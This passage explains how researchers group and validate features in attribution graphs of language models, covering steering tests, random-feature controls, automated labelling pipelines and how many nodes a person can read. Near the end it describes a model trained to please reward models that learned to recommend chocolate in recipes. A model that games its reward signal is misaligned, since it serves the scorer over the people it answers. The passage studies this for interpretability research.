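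In a graph where A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, suppressing A will weaken B whether or not the explanation is right. The informative results are the effects on C and the token. In the addition test, suppressing "ends in 6" weakens "_6 + _9" almost automatically. The informative results are that "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" also weakened while "sum about 92" held steady.

In the acronym graph, suppressing "Digital" weakened "say D_", which is one step away. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", which is consistent with the diagram, where the model combines the two letters at that point. For the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group. If one group had worked through the other, suppressing the earlier one should have weakened the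 later one strongly, so the result supports two parallel paths.

Effects far from the change are the most informative and the hardest to predict. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. They call their validation "very coarse". They usually changed several features at once, checked only whether later groups rose or fell, and tried several end layers before reporting the one with the largest effect. Reporting only the largest effect makes a weak effect look stronger, so it is better to publish the results for every end layer tried, or to choose the layer from the graph in advance.

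#### Why steering often goes far beyond zero

Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, but that is often not enough to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to use negative multiples of the original value instead. When they added a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often gave it a much higher activation than it normally has. They suspect that even a correct group captures only part of the mechanism. For example, if a group includes three of five "Texas" features, the other two still contribute, and negative values on the three compensate for them.

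Group size also affects how strong an intervention a test needs. In the acronym test, a factor of −1 hardly affected the answer when applied to "say _A", though it worked on other groups. The "say _A" group has only one feature, which affects the output mostly through "say DA_". A factor of −5 did change the answer, so a researcher who tried only −1 would wrongly drop "say _A" from the explanation.

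Large factors create a different risk, because pushing a model hard enough will change almost any answer, and more extreme values make the test less like what happens on a real prompt. An effect that appears at −1 is stronger evidence than one that needs −10, so results should include the factor, preferably with the answers at several factors.

#### Comparing with random features

A control experiment can show whether the effect depends on the group's meaning or only on the size of the intervention. Birardi and Paulo ran one with the hand-made Dallas groups on Gemma-2 2B. For each of the 49 other states, they took the prompt about a city there, suppressed that state's features, amplified the Dallas ones, and checked whether the model's answer became "Austin". It did for 38 states. Random sets with the same number of features in the same layers produced "Austin" for none. Sets of about 100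 features chosen for their high influence produced it for six, even though they had more total influence than the labelled groups.

The test was lenient, because a swap counted if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, and when a swap failed, the search raised or lowered the amplification (20 times by default). The random sets were tested with similar leniency and still failed, so leniency alone doesn't explain the 38 successes. But some of the combinations amplified features for the capital itself, and strengthening "Austin" features will tend to produce "Austin" whatever route the model normally takes. The result is therefore good evidence that the labels are right, but weaker evidence for the steps between the groups. Only the Dallas groups were made by hand, and an automatic method produced the groups for the other states.

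The experiment has one advantage over Anthropic's because Birardi and Paulo let the attention patterns change. With fixed patterns, they could not have seen whether the model compensated by attending elsewhere.

A small version of the control is enough for a researcher's own diagram. The researcher steers the group, then steers the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers by the same factor. If both change the answer in the same way, the experiment has not confirmed anything about the group.

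### Saving and sharing the result

Grouping features by hand involves many judgments, so other people need to be able to inspect the groups. They can do so through the link to an annotated graph, which also stores each supernode's name and members. A reader who opens the link to Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph can click on a member of "Texas", read its dashboard, and regroup the nodes if the label doesn't fit.

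A graph on a local circuit-tracer server is harder to share because its address works only on the researcher's own machine. Uploading the graph to Neuronpedia solves this. According to the site's page *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, the user then connects the graph to feature details already on the site or uploads new ones. Reviewers need these details because, without example texts for a supernode's members, they see only its name.

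The Dallas link contains no steering settings, so the researcher has to publish the experiment separately. Another person needs the following to repeat it:

- the features in each group, with their positions
- the new value or factor for each group
- the patching method and the range of layers
- whether the attention patterns were fixed
- the changes in the later groups as well as in the answer
- the result of the control with random features

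A notebook is the easiest way to record the groups and their tests. Hanna and colleagues include one with circuit-tracer that contains annotated Gemma-2 2B graphs and the interventions that test them. If a graph of Gemma-2 2B is on Neuronpedia, a skeptical reader can steer the groups on the page without writing code, and can try steering factors or groupings that the original researcher did not.

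## Letting a language model label and group the nodes

Annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so a researcher can finish perhaps five in a working day. Three pipelines use a language model for part of this work. They collect different evidence about each node, and only one lets the language model choose the groups.

| Pipeline | Evidence about a node | What sorts nodes into groups | Job of the language model |
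|---|---|---|---|
| Description grouping | Example texts and promoted tokens | GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model | Describing features and grouping them |
| ADAG | Prompt tokens that drive it and outputs it affects | A clustering algorithm | Labelling the finished groups |
| Probe prompting | Response to a handful of test prompts | Fixed rules | Writing the test prompts |

Description grouping is the method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which doesn't give its pipeline a name.

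### Grouping features by their descriptions

Description grouping runs on graphs of Gemma-2 2B with per-layer transcoders and has four steps:

1. **Describe.** For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five texts that activate it strongly, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and the original prompt. It returns a label of up to five words and a short elaboration.
2. **Propose groups.** The model receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the prompt and the three likeliest next tokens. It names groups, puts features into them and leaves irrelevant features out.
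3. **Assign the rest.** The other features follow in batches of 50. Each one joins an existing group, stays out or, rarely, starts a new group.
4. **Refine.** The model merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups that have no connection to the prompt or the answer.

The cost grows with the size of the graph. It is about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one of about 585.

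The written instructions contain judgments that a researcher might not share. The second step forbids groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". This removes clutter from the Dallas graph, but another of the pipeline's test prompts is "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and a feature for plural subjects may be the most important one in that graph. Anyone who studies grammar with this pipeline has to rewrite the instructions first.

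The model also has the prompt and the likely answer when it names the groups, so it could infer that "Texas" belongs between "Dallas" and "Austin". The instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions, but nothing enforces this.

### Comparison with groups made by people

The team tested the pipeline on 15 Gemma-2 2B graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. It used two scores, both of which rely on a language model as the judge. A model first writes a description of each group from the descriptions of its members. The judge then takes two tests:

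- In feature detection, it sees the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one feature that belongs to the group. Guessing gives 10%.
- In text detection, it sees ten texts and has to pick the five that activate features in the group. Guessing gives 50%.

| Groups made by | Features grouped | Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
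| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random assignment | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The test favors the pipeline in two ways, so the gap between 66.6% and 93.4% is weaker evidence for the pipeline than it looks. The pipeline sorts features by their descriptions, and the judge in feature detection matches descriptions too. People also used the prompt and the surrounding graph, which the judge doesn't see.

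Another problem is that the wrong options come from features the annotator left out. People grouped about 34 features in graphs of about 585, so the rest probably include many that would fit, such as one more "Texas" feature. The full pipeline has already grouped those features, so the ones it leaves out are easy to rule out. This would explain why its score is near 82% when it covers the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 features but 93% when it covers the whole graph.

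Text detection avoids the first bias, and the automatic and human groups score about the same on it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored about one point higher. The automatic groups are therefore about as coherent as the human ones, but these scores don't show that they are better.

A second test used the 100 Dallas-type questions whose graphs the team had pruned at a threshold of 0.4. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them and missed a suitable feature in two others. Setting the group's features to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions that the model got wrong.

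This is good evidence that the groups matter to the model's computation. But the instructions use examples from the same subject, such as preferring "say California" to "say a place", so the rate would probably be lower than 97% on an unfamiliar task.

The pipeline did worse on raw MLP neurons than on transcoder features. On the same capital questions, it grouped 60.2% of the features but only 21.6% of the neurons, and in a question about Burlington it found no "Vermont" group among the neurons. Some of the gap comes from graph size, since the neuron graphs had about 148 nodes and the feature graphs about 45, and less influential nodes are harder to group. But the pipeline grouped 45% of the top 150 transcoder features on the 15 human-annotated graphs, so size doesn't explain the whole gap, and many neurons probably have no short description that fits.

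### Grouping neurons by what drives them and what they affect

ADAG, which works with neurons, relies on measurements instead of example texts. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the model's encoding of prompt token $i$, and $y_j$ is the model's score for candidate output $j$. The first list shows how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation. The second shows how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate output.

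*ADAG* argues that a neuron's example texts and promoted tokens reveal too little, because they describe the neuron only at the token where it is active. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model, the eight preceding tokens explained activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended more and more on text further back.

#### The similarity measure

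To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG compares their input lists and their output lists separately. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two results, $a$ for inputs and $b$ for outputs, with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. The pairs below are invented, and in each one both neurons respond to "Dallas".

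| Effect on the output | Input similarity | Output similarity | Simple average | ADAG's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promote "Austin" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| They promote partly different answers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| One promotes "Austin", the other suppresses it | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |

ADAG's measure separates the last two neurons, whereas a simple average would leave some similarity between them. ADAG averages this score over all the prompts where both neurons are in the graph, then runs spectral clustering, which groups neurons that are similar to each other.

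When ADAG sorted neurons into 64 groups on questions about capitals, almost no pair within a group had opposite effects on every candidate answer. With a standard clustering method applied directly to the profiles, 10.3% of pairs did. ADAG's groups were still not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so many neurons sit close to a boundary between groups.

The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance. The team chose 64 for capitals and 256 for addition. Every neuron then belongs to a group, whereas grouping by description can leave a feature out.

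#### Labels from a model and from an expert

To label a group, ADAG has one language model write candidate descriptions of what drives the group or what it promotes. Another model reads only the description and predicts the group's numbers. ADAG scores each candidate by the correlation between the predicted and true numbers and keeps the best one. Claude Opus 4.6 then shortens it to a label of one to three words.

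The team compared this method with an expert on eight groups that people had made for the Dallas question. Both received the same examples.

| Type of description | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| What the group promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model and the expert each did better on four of the eight groups at describing what drives the group. The model did better on seven groups at describing outputs and tied on the other. However, the model's score is the best of 20 attempts, which the expert didn't get, and ADAG picked the winner with the same measure that the comparison reports. Raising the number of attempts from 5 to 20 substantially improved the input descriptions, so part of the model's lead on outputs probably comes from the selection. The comparison also involved only one expert and one circuit.

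Steering gives more independent support. Llama answers the Dallas question with "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Setting the group "capital city first token" to zero changed the answer to "Texas" at 93.4%. Doing the same to "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results resemble those from hand-made groups. Of the 25 groups tested on this question, 22 left "Austin" at 94% or higher, including some with names like "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". A researcher can then remove such groups from the diagram.

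Labels alone would be a poor guide to what to cut. In a repeat on Qwen3 32B, the label "Sacramento S-capitals" seems irrelevant to Dallas, but setting that group to zero reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The paper's text describes it as a broad group for capitals. Labels can also change. Llama's group 39 is labelled "small state names" in the steering results and "Delaware Wyoming" in the list of descriptions, probably because the labelling model ran more than once.

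### Grouping features by their response to test prompts

Probe prompting starts with a Neuronpedia graph of Gemma-2 2B with cross-layer transcoders. A language model extracts the main concepts from the graph's prompt and writes four or five short test prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software measures how strongly each feature in the graph responds to every token of these test prompts.

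The test prompts can correct a misleading first impression. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 peaks on the word "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On a test prompt that ends in "the capital city", it peaks on "the", directly before "capital", and is about 17 times as active. The pipeline therefore names it "Say (capital)".

The language model's work ends with the test prompts. Fixed rules then give each feature a role, and the first rule that fits decides:

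1. If the feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the test prompts, it is a detector for that token, such as "Texas".
2. If it peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" and is in layer 7 or later, it promotes an output. Its name comes from a content word within seven tokens, as in "Say (Austin)".
3. If its activity spreads across the whole prompt, it stands for a relationship, such as "(capital) related".
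4. If it peaks on several related content words, it stands for a concept.

Features with the same role and name become one group. A researcher can trace every assignment to a number and change the rule, which is an advantage over relying on a language model's judgment. Birardi and Paulo found that moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But the rules depend on a list of 87 English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until Birardi and Paulo added French function words.

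The June 2026 revision of their paper reports that the pipeline put 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. These groups scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made groups. Much of the gain probably comes from the pipeline grouping over 20 times as many features.

#### Swapping one answer for another

In the test that steered other states' prompts toward "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the hand-made Dallas groups for 38. The hand-made groups needed far fewer features, amplifying four per attempt, while the automatic groups amplified 96 on average.

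Birardi and Paulo then ran the same kind of swap between all the entities in four subjects. They first used all three groups (for capitals, the city, state and capital) at a fixed strength. They then tried every combination of groups, tuning the strength after a failure, and counted the best result.

| Subject | Swaps | Success, fixed setting | Success, best setting per swap | Success, random features |
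|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Characters and their authors | 90 | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products and company founders | 132 | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings and painters | 90 | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features also got three tries and a tuned strength, so the groups clearly carry information about the entities. But the best setting differs from swap to swap, so a researcher with a new graph, who doesn't know it in advance, can reasonably expect a result between the two columns. For capitals, always using the state and capital groups gave 43.6% at the fixed strength.

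In the controls, random features made the original answer disappear in 74% to 88% of swaps, and in three of the four subjects they did so more often than the labelled groups. In a steering experiment, the appearance of the predicted new answer is therefore much stronger evidence for a group than the disappearance of the original one.

The group names make features look more specific than they are. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, where the answer should be Sacramento. Fifteen features that the rules had named "Say (Austin)" in the first graph became "Say (Sacramento)" in the second, and four "Texas" features became "California". They rightly count this as a sensible change of role. But a feature that can be either "Texas" or "California" presumably responds to states in general, so its name describes only its role on one prompt.

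### Coherent groups without a mechanism

Groups can score well on detection tests without explaining the calculation. A language model sorted the 1,885 group names that description grouping produced on about 200 addition problems. About 65% referred to a token in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to a number to output. Only 12 names, or less than 1%, described a step in the calculation. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still reached 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection.

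The likely cause is that the pipeline is given only example texts. Relying on example texts also misled people who labelled "_6 + _9" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But nobody has shown that the Gemma-2 2B graphs contain the same kind of feature. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, so for 114 + 405 it first has to produce only the "5". Some of the missing labels may belong to steps that this small model doesn't take.

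ADAG got further on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct because it traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which took about six hours on four GPUs. Its groups include "sums near 42", which is active when the sum is around 40 or 140, and a group for even sums. In effect, the pipeline builds the operand plot that revealed the labelling mistake in Claude.

Even so, the groups didn't explain the answer to a particular problem. For 18 + 24, the team tried both zeroing and doubling each group in the graph. The top answer was 42 every time, and its probability never fell below 70%. Several groups may do the same job, so suppressing related groups together would be a better test. Some labels are also hard to accept, such as "first operand 86" for a group in a problem whose first number is 18.

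### Choosing which graphs to read

Cheap annotation can also help a researcher decide which graphs to open. The team behind description grouping collected 1,000 unfinished snippets from Wikipedia, annotated a graph for each, and had GPT-5.4 rate the annotated graphs from 1 to 10 on five criteria. These included hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. At about $0.05 per graph, grouping all of them would cost around $50. The ratings cut the 1,000 graphs to 10, and the researchers judged two of those interesting:

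- For "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", Gemma-2 2B predicts "Fork". Many active features relate to rivers, although the prompt mentions no water. When the model continued the text, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".
- For "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", it predicts "Animated". The graph has separate groups for several award categories, so the model seems to promote several possible continuations at once.

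The paper suggests that the river features reflect planning ahead. They could instead promote "Fork" directly, because it is a common part of river names. The paper reports no steering test on this graph that would distinguish between the two explanations.

Two interesting graphs out of ten is a useful yield for someone who would otherwise open graphs at random. The paper doesn't report a check of the 990 graphs the filter rejected, so the number of interesting graphs the filter missed is unknown. The judge read only the prompt, the answer, the group names and some feature descriptions. Its criteria came from mechanisms Anthropic had already described, such as the Dallas circuit, so the filter is better suited to finding new cases of known mechanisms than new kinds of mechanism.

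### Whether automation makes larger graphs usable

The strongest evidence for the claim is the comparison on the 15 graphs, where the full pipeline grouped six times as many features as people did but produced only about two more groups. A diagram of eight boxes is as easy to read when it represents 207 features as when it represents 34.

However, the average box then holds about 25 features instead of five. Grouping by description also ignores edges, layers and token positions. If a feature is active on both "Dallas" and "is", its nodes at those two tokens have the same description and will probably end up in the same group. Merging them hides the step, shown in the hand-made Dallas diagram, where information moves to the end of the prompt.

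The larger groups also leave out most of the graph. The pipeline grouped about 207 of 585 features, and the paper doesn't report how much of the influence they carry. The probe prompting paper does report this. Its groups cover more of the computation than the hand-made ones, but the extra features made almost no difference to the swaps.

None of the three papers tested whether reading an automatic diagram helps a person understand the model better, for example by asking readers to predict the result of a steering experiment. Such a study could compare handmade diagrams of small graphs with automatic diagrams of large ones. The evidence so far supports using these pipelines to analyze more graphs of a familiar size, but it doesn't show that a person can follow a larger graph.

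### What the researcher still has to check

Automatic groups are a good first draft, and the researcher can check them in less time than it takes to build them. The most useful checks follow from the failures above:

- **Ungrouped features with high influence.** They may belong to a mechanism that the instructions exclude, such as grammar.
- **Large groups.** Sorting the members by layer and token position shows whether the group combines several steps.
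- **Groups that look irrelevant.** Steering each group once is safer than trusting its name, as "Sacramento S-capitals" showed.
- **Specific names.** A "Texas" group should weaken or disappear in the graph for a city in another state.
- **Edges between groups.** Language models don't examine them in any of these pipelines, so the order of the steps is the researcher's own claim to test.

Running the pipeline twice on the same graph also takes little compute. The paper on description grouping reports repeating its scoring questions five times but doesn't mention repeating the grouping. If a feature changes groups between runs, the researcher should read its dashboard before relying on it.

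## How large a graph a researcher can work with

How large a graph a researcher can work with depends on whether one counts the nodes the software can display, the nodes whose dashboards or edges the researcher reads, or the nodes that end up in the explanation. For example, when a language model does the grouping, a diagram of eight boxes can represent 207 features, but it gives little indication of how many of them a person has looked at.

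The three numbers can differ widely within a single graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compared people with the description-grouping pipeline on 15 Gemma-2 2B graphs. It kept about 585 features per graph, and people had grouped about 34 of them, or 6%. The real share is probably higher, because the annotators may have worked from smaller graphs. For example, Hanna and colleagues displayed the Dallas graph at a threshold of 0.6, while the comparison used 0.7. Nobody recorded how many features the annotators read and rejected.

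### What the software can display

Displaying nodes is the easiest of the three. By default, circuit-tracer computes a graph with up to 7,500 feature nodes. Pruned graphs for image prompts had up to about 2,000 features, and Anthropic's public page on addition covers 2,931. The viewers can handle this many nodes because they don't draw every edge at once.

The harder problem is fitting as much of the model's computation as possible into a given number of nodes. A researcher can get a small graph either by using a transcoder with few active features or by pruning the graph from a denser transcoder. In the August 2025 review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2, a small model. They built graphs from transcoders of the same design with different numbers of active features, pruned them at several thresholds, and measured the replacement score at each final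 size.

They found that neither extreme worked best, and they advise using a transcoder with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the researcher wants to see after pruning. To end with ten nodes per token, a researcher would start with 50 to 100 active features per token. A 20-token prompt would then have 1,000 to 2,000 feature nodes before pruning and about 200 after. Anthropic's largest transcoder for its 18-layer model is within this range, with 88 active features per token.

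### Hours per graph

Most of what is known about how long it takes to read a graph comes from the people who built the tools. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, for prompts where the method works, getting the overall picture takes one to two hours, plus time for validation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers published the same day, gave "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. The longer estimate may include validation, though the summary doesn't break it down.

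These are self-reports. They describe the researchers' impressions of their own work, not timed sessions with a known number of readers. Three things probably make them optimistic for anyone else:

- They apply "to a trained eye". Lindsey and colleagues call the interface fairly complex and say it takes some time to become proficient, but they don't say how long.
- Anthropic's team had a fuller version of the interface than the one it released.
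- The times are for graphs that led to an explanation, which most did not.

Automatic labels have improved since March 2025, which should shorten the work. By how much is unknown.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* also changes the estimate, citing Lindsey and colleagues for the claim that "fully annotating" a graph can take one to two researcher-hours. The original estimate was for seeing the overall picture, which is a much smaller job. Fully annotating a graph of 585 features in two hours would leave about 12 seconds per feature, which is not enough time to read the example texts. The time an automatic pipeline saves therefore depends on whether it is compared with an hour or two of selective reading or with several days of complete annotation, which people don't normally do.

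Lindsey and colleagues also argue that reading a graph is much faster than guessing a mechanism, building a test for it, and starting again if the guess is wrong. Without a graph, the total time is the number of guesses multiplied by the time per test, so eight guesses at half a day each would take four days. With a graph, most of the work is in training the transcoder beforehand, and researchers can reuse it for every later prompt. This is a good argument when the mechanism is hard to guess. If only two or three mechanisms are plausible, testing them directly may be quicker, especially on a model that has no transcoders.

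Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. They probably looked at most of them only briefly, since reading them all at one to two hours each would have taken 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

### How many prompts lead to an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. This self-reported figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as satisfying, so another team might get a different share from the same model.

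The estimate of one to two hours covers only successful prompts, and only a quarter of prompts succeed. If a failed prompt takes as long as a successful one, a researcher needs an average of four to eight hours per explanation. If failures are obvious after ten minutes, the average is 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The true figure is probably in between, since a graph can look promising for an hour before the important path ends in an error node.

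At a success rate of one in four, a researcher who tries eight unrelated prompts has about a 90% chance of explaining at least one. The chance is lower with eight rewordings of the same question, because they tend to fail for the same reason. It makes more sense to vary the task, or to switch to another transcoder set after two or three similar failures.

Success also varies within one task. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one. A researcher can't tell which is true from the graph alone.

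The published diagrams all come from successful cases, which Lindsey and colleagues call a biased sample, so the typical published diagram is easier to read than the typical graph. Lindsey and colleagues also tagged some nodes in the Haiku graphs so that pruning would keep them. Someone who opens one of these graphs sees the nodes the researchers already knew were important, and may find the mechanism faster than the researchers did.

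### How many nodes a researcher can inspect

Tracing backward from the output, a researcher usually reads only each node's strongest inputs. If they follow the top $b$ inputs of every node for $k$ steps, the number of nodes they meet is at most

$$b + b^2 + \cdots + b^k$$

| Steps back from the output | Top 3 inputs | Top 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 | 39 | 155 |
| 4 | 120 | 780 |

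These are upper limits, because branches often lead to the same node. Even so, the length of the paths matters more than the size of the graph. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If we round these to two and four steps and follow the top five inputs at each node, we reach at most 30 and 780 nodes, respectively. In two hours, a researcher could read all 30 nodes but would have to skip most of the 780.

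This resembles finding a route through an ordinary network diagram, where every extra step multiplies the possible turns. But it differs in several ways, so a size limit measured on drawn networks would carry over only in part:

- The viewer lists a node's neighbors by strength, so the reader doesn't have to follow one line through a tangle of others.
- An ordinary route has a known start and end. In an attribution graph, the researcher knows the output but has to find out which tokens matter, and there are usually several routes to find.
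- Each node has to be interpreted. A reader who follows the correct edges can still reach a false conclusion by mislabelling one feature.

The lists make it easy to find a node's neighbors, so the slow parts are labelling nodes and remembering them. Ameisen and colleagues say the basic challenge is finding abstractions and interfaces that keep the cognitive load manageable. They want each feature to be interpretable on its own mainly so that the reader doesn't have to think about all of them at once.

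The reported reading time gives a rough limit on how many nodes a researcher can inspect. Suppose a researcher spends half a session on individual features and half tracing and grouping.

| Time per feature | One-hour session | Two-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds (checking an automatic label) | 120 | 240 |
| 1 minute (reading several examples) | 30 | 60 |
| 3 minutes (comparing candidate labels) | 10 | 20 |

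The pace in the last row is probably too slow to be typical. People grouped about 34 features per Gemma graph, and they must have read at least that many unless they grouped some from labels alone. A realistic range is therefore 30 to 240 features, though reaching the upper end depends on automatic labels that the reader mostly trusts. The pace is an assumption, so the range could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

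Many pruned graphs have a shape that makes them easier to work with than their node count suggests. The last token has nodes in all layers, while earlier tokens have nodes only in the lower layers. Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as the model first collecting information from earlier tokens, then doing most of the remaining computation at the last one. A researcher can therefore start with the last token's nodes and look at earlier tokens only where an edge leads to them.

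Researchers also often find the same feature active on several neighboring tokens, usually with similar inputs and outputs. Reading one of these nodes and glancing at the edges of the others is normally enough.

### What ends up in the explanation

Researchers leave out most of the features they inspect. Many are necessary but unremarkable, and omitting them costs little.

In late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that are active just before a certain word but make that word less likely. One in the Dallas graph lowers the probability of "Austin". The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but are uncertain about their exact role. Omitting these features makes the diagram cleaner but leaves out part of what determines the answer's probability.

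The most serious omissions are whole routes, because almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues examined had several routes working in parallel. For example, they examined a model trained to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its training included a bias toward mentioning chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate".

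The researchers expected features representing the reward models' biases to explain this answer. The graph contained a path from those features to "chocolate", but it was weak. Several stronger paths began at ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. The model seems to have learned a direct habit of suggesting chocolate as well as the more general tendency to please.

Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A diagram showing only that route would have passed the steering test while omitting the stronger routes. Steering can confirm that part of the graph matters, but it can't show that the researcher has found enough of it. To find that out, the researcher has to check how much of the output's input comes from the chosen groups.

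Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that a faithful description would apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". The usual diagram thus has about ten boxes because researchers chose what to communicate, not because the computation has about ten parts.

### The page with 2,931 addition features

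Anthropic's interface for addition covers 2,931 features of the 18-layer model that are prominent on two-digit sums, roughly five times as many as the larger Gemma graphs. Ameisen and colleagues report that most of the connections make sense. If so, a reader can work with thousands of features in at least some circumstances, despite the small numbers above.

The page shows something different from an attribution graph. Its edges are virtual weights, which measure how strongly one feature feeds another through the residual stream, whatever the prompt:

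$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell}$ is the vector the source feature writes at layer $\ell$, $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the vector the target feature reads with, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The sum covers the layers between the two features. If the source writes (0.5, 0.1) at one layer and (0.3, −0.1) at the next, and the target reads with (1, 2), the virtual weight is 0.8. An activation of 3 in the source then adds 2.4 to the target's pre-activation.

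The 2,931 features have about 4.3 million possible pairs, so no one reads the whole graph. Even at five seconds per feature, looking at each one once would take about four hours. A user has to start from one feature and explore its connections.

#### Why the page is readable

One reason is that the descriptions are exact. An operand plot covers every two-digit problem, and a researcher can recognize its stripes and grids much faster than a pattern across twenty text samples.

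The features also fall into a few kinds, unlike those in graphs of ordinary text. Some detect one of the numbers being added, others work like entries in an addition table, and the rest represent properties of the sum. A reader who knows these kinds can quickly classify a new feature and predict which others it should connect to.

Virtual weights are exact, but some of them describe connections that have no effect on what the model does, a problem called interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature without limiting the subject, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

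Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this sample. They treat this result as suggestive, because a larger sample might have included a text where both features were active.

Limiting the page to one task removes much of this interference. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems. Because the remaining features are active on the same task, there is a reason for them to be connected. Describing every feature in the transcoder perfectly would not have removed the interference, because the unused connections would still be there.

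#### Whether it would work for other subjects

Outside a narrow task, the alternative is to rank connections by how they are used. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The example below uses invented numbers for four texts.

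| Feature | Activations on the four texts | Virtual weight from the source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 4, 0, 2 | – | – |
| Target 1 | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Target 2 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Target 1 has the larger virtual weight, but it is never active at the same time as the source, so the ranking removes it. For the game feature, the ranking also removed many unrelated concepts and kept the sensible connections, such as one to a feature about ultimate frisbee.

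Ranking connections this way is less reliable than limiting the task. The ranking depends heavily on which features happen to be active together, and it can place connections with tiny virtual weights high on the list. If one feature always silences another, the two are rarely active together, so their connection drops off the list even though it matters.

The addition page therefore suggests that a reader can find their way among thousands of features if someone can list every possible input to the task. This might work for the years in "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", since a century has only 100 possible starting years and a strip of 100 values could show each feature's activity on all of them. It wouldn't work for requests that a model might refuse, because no one can list them all.

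Even for addition, the description is complete only for the chosen problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses addition features in very different texts that require a sum, and an operand plot doesn't show what the features do there. The page also omits attention's contribution, including how the two numbers reach the "=" token.

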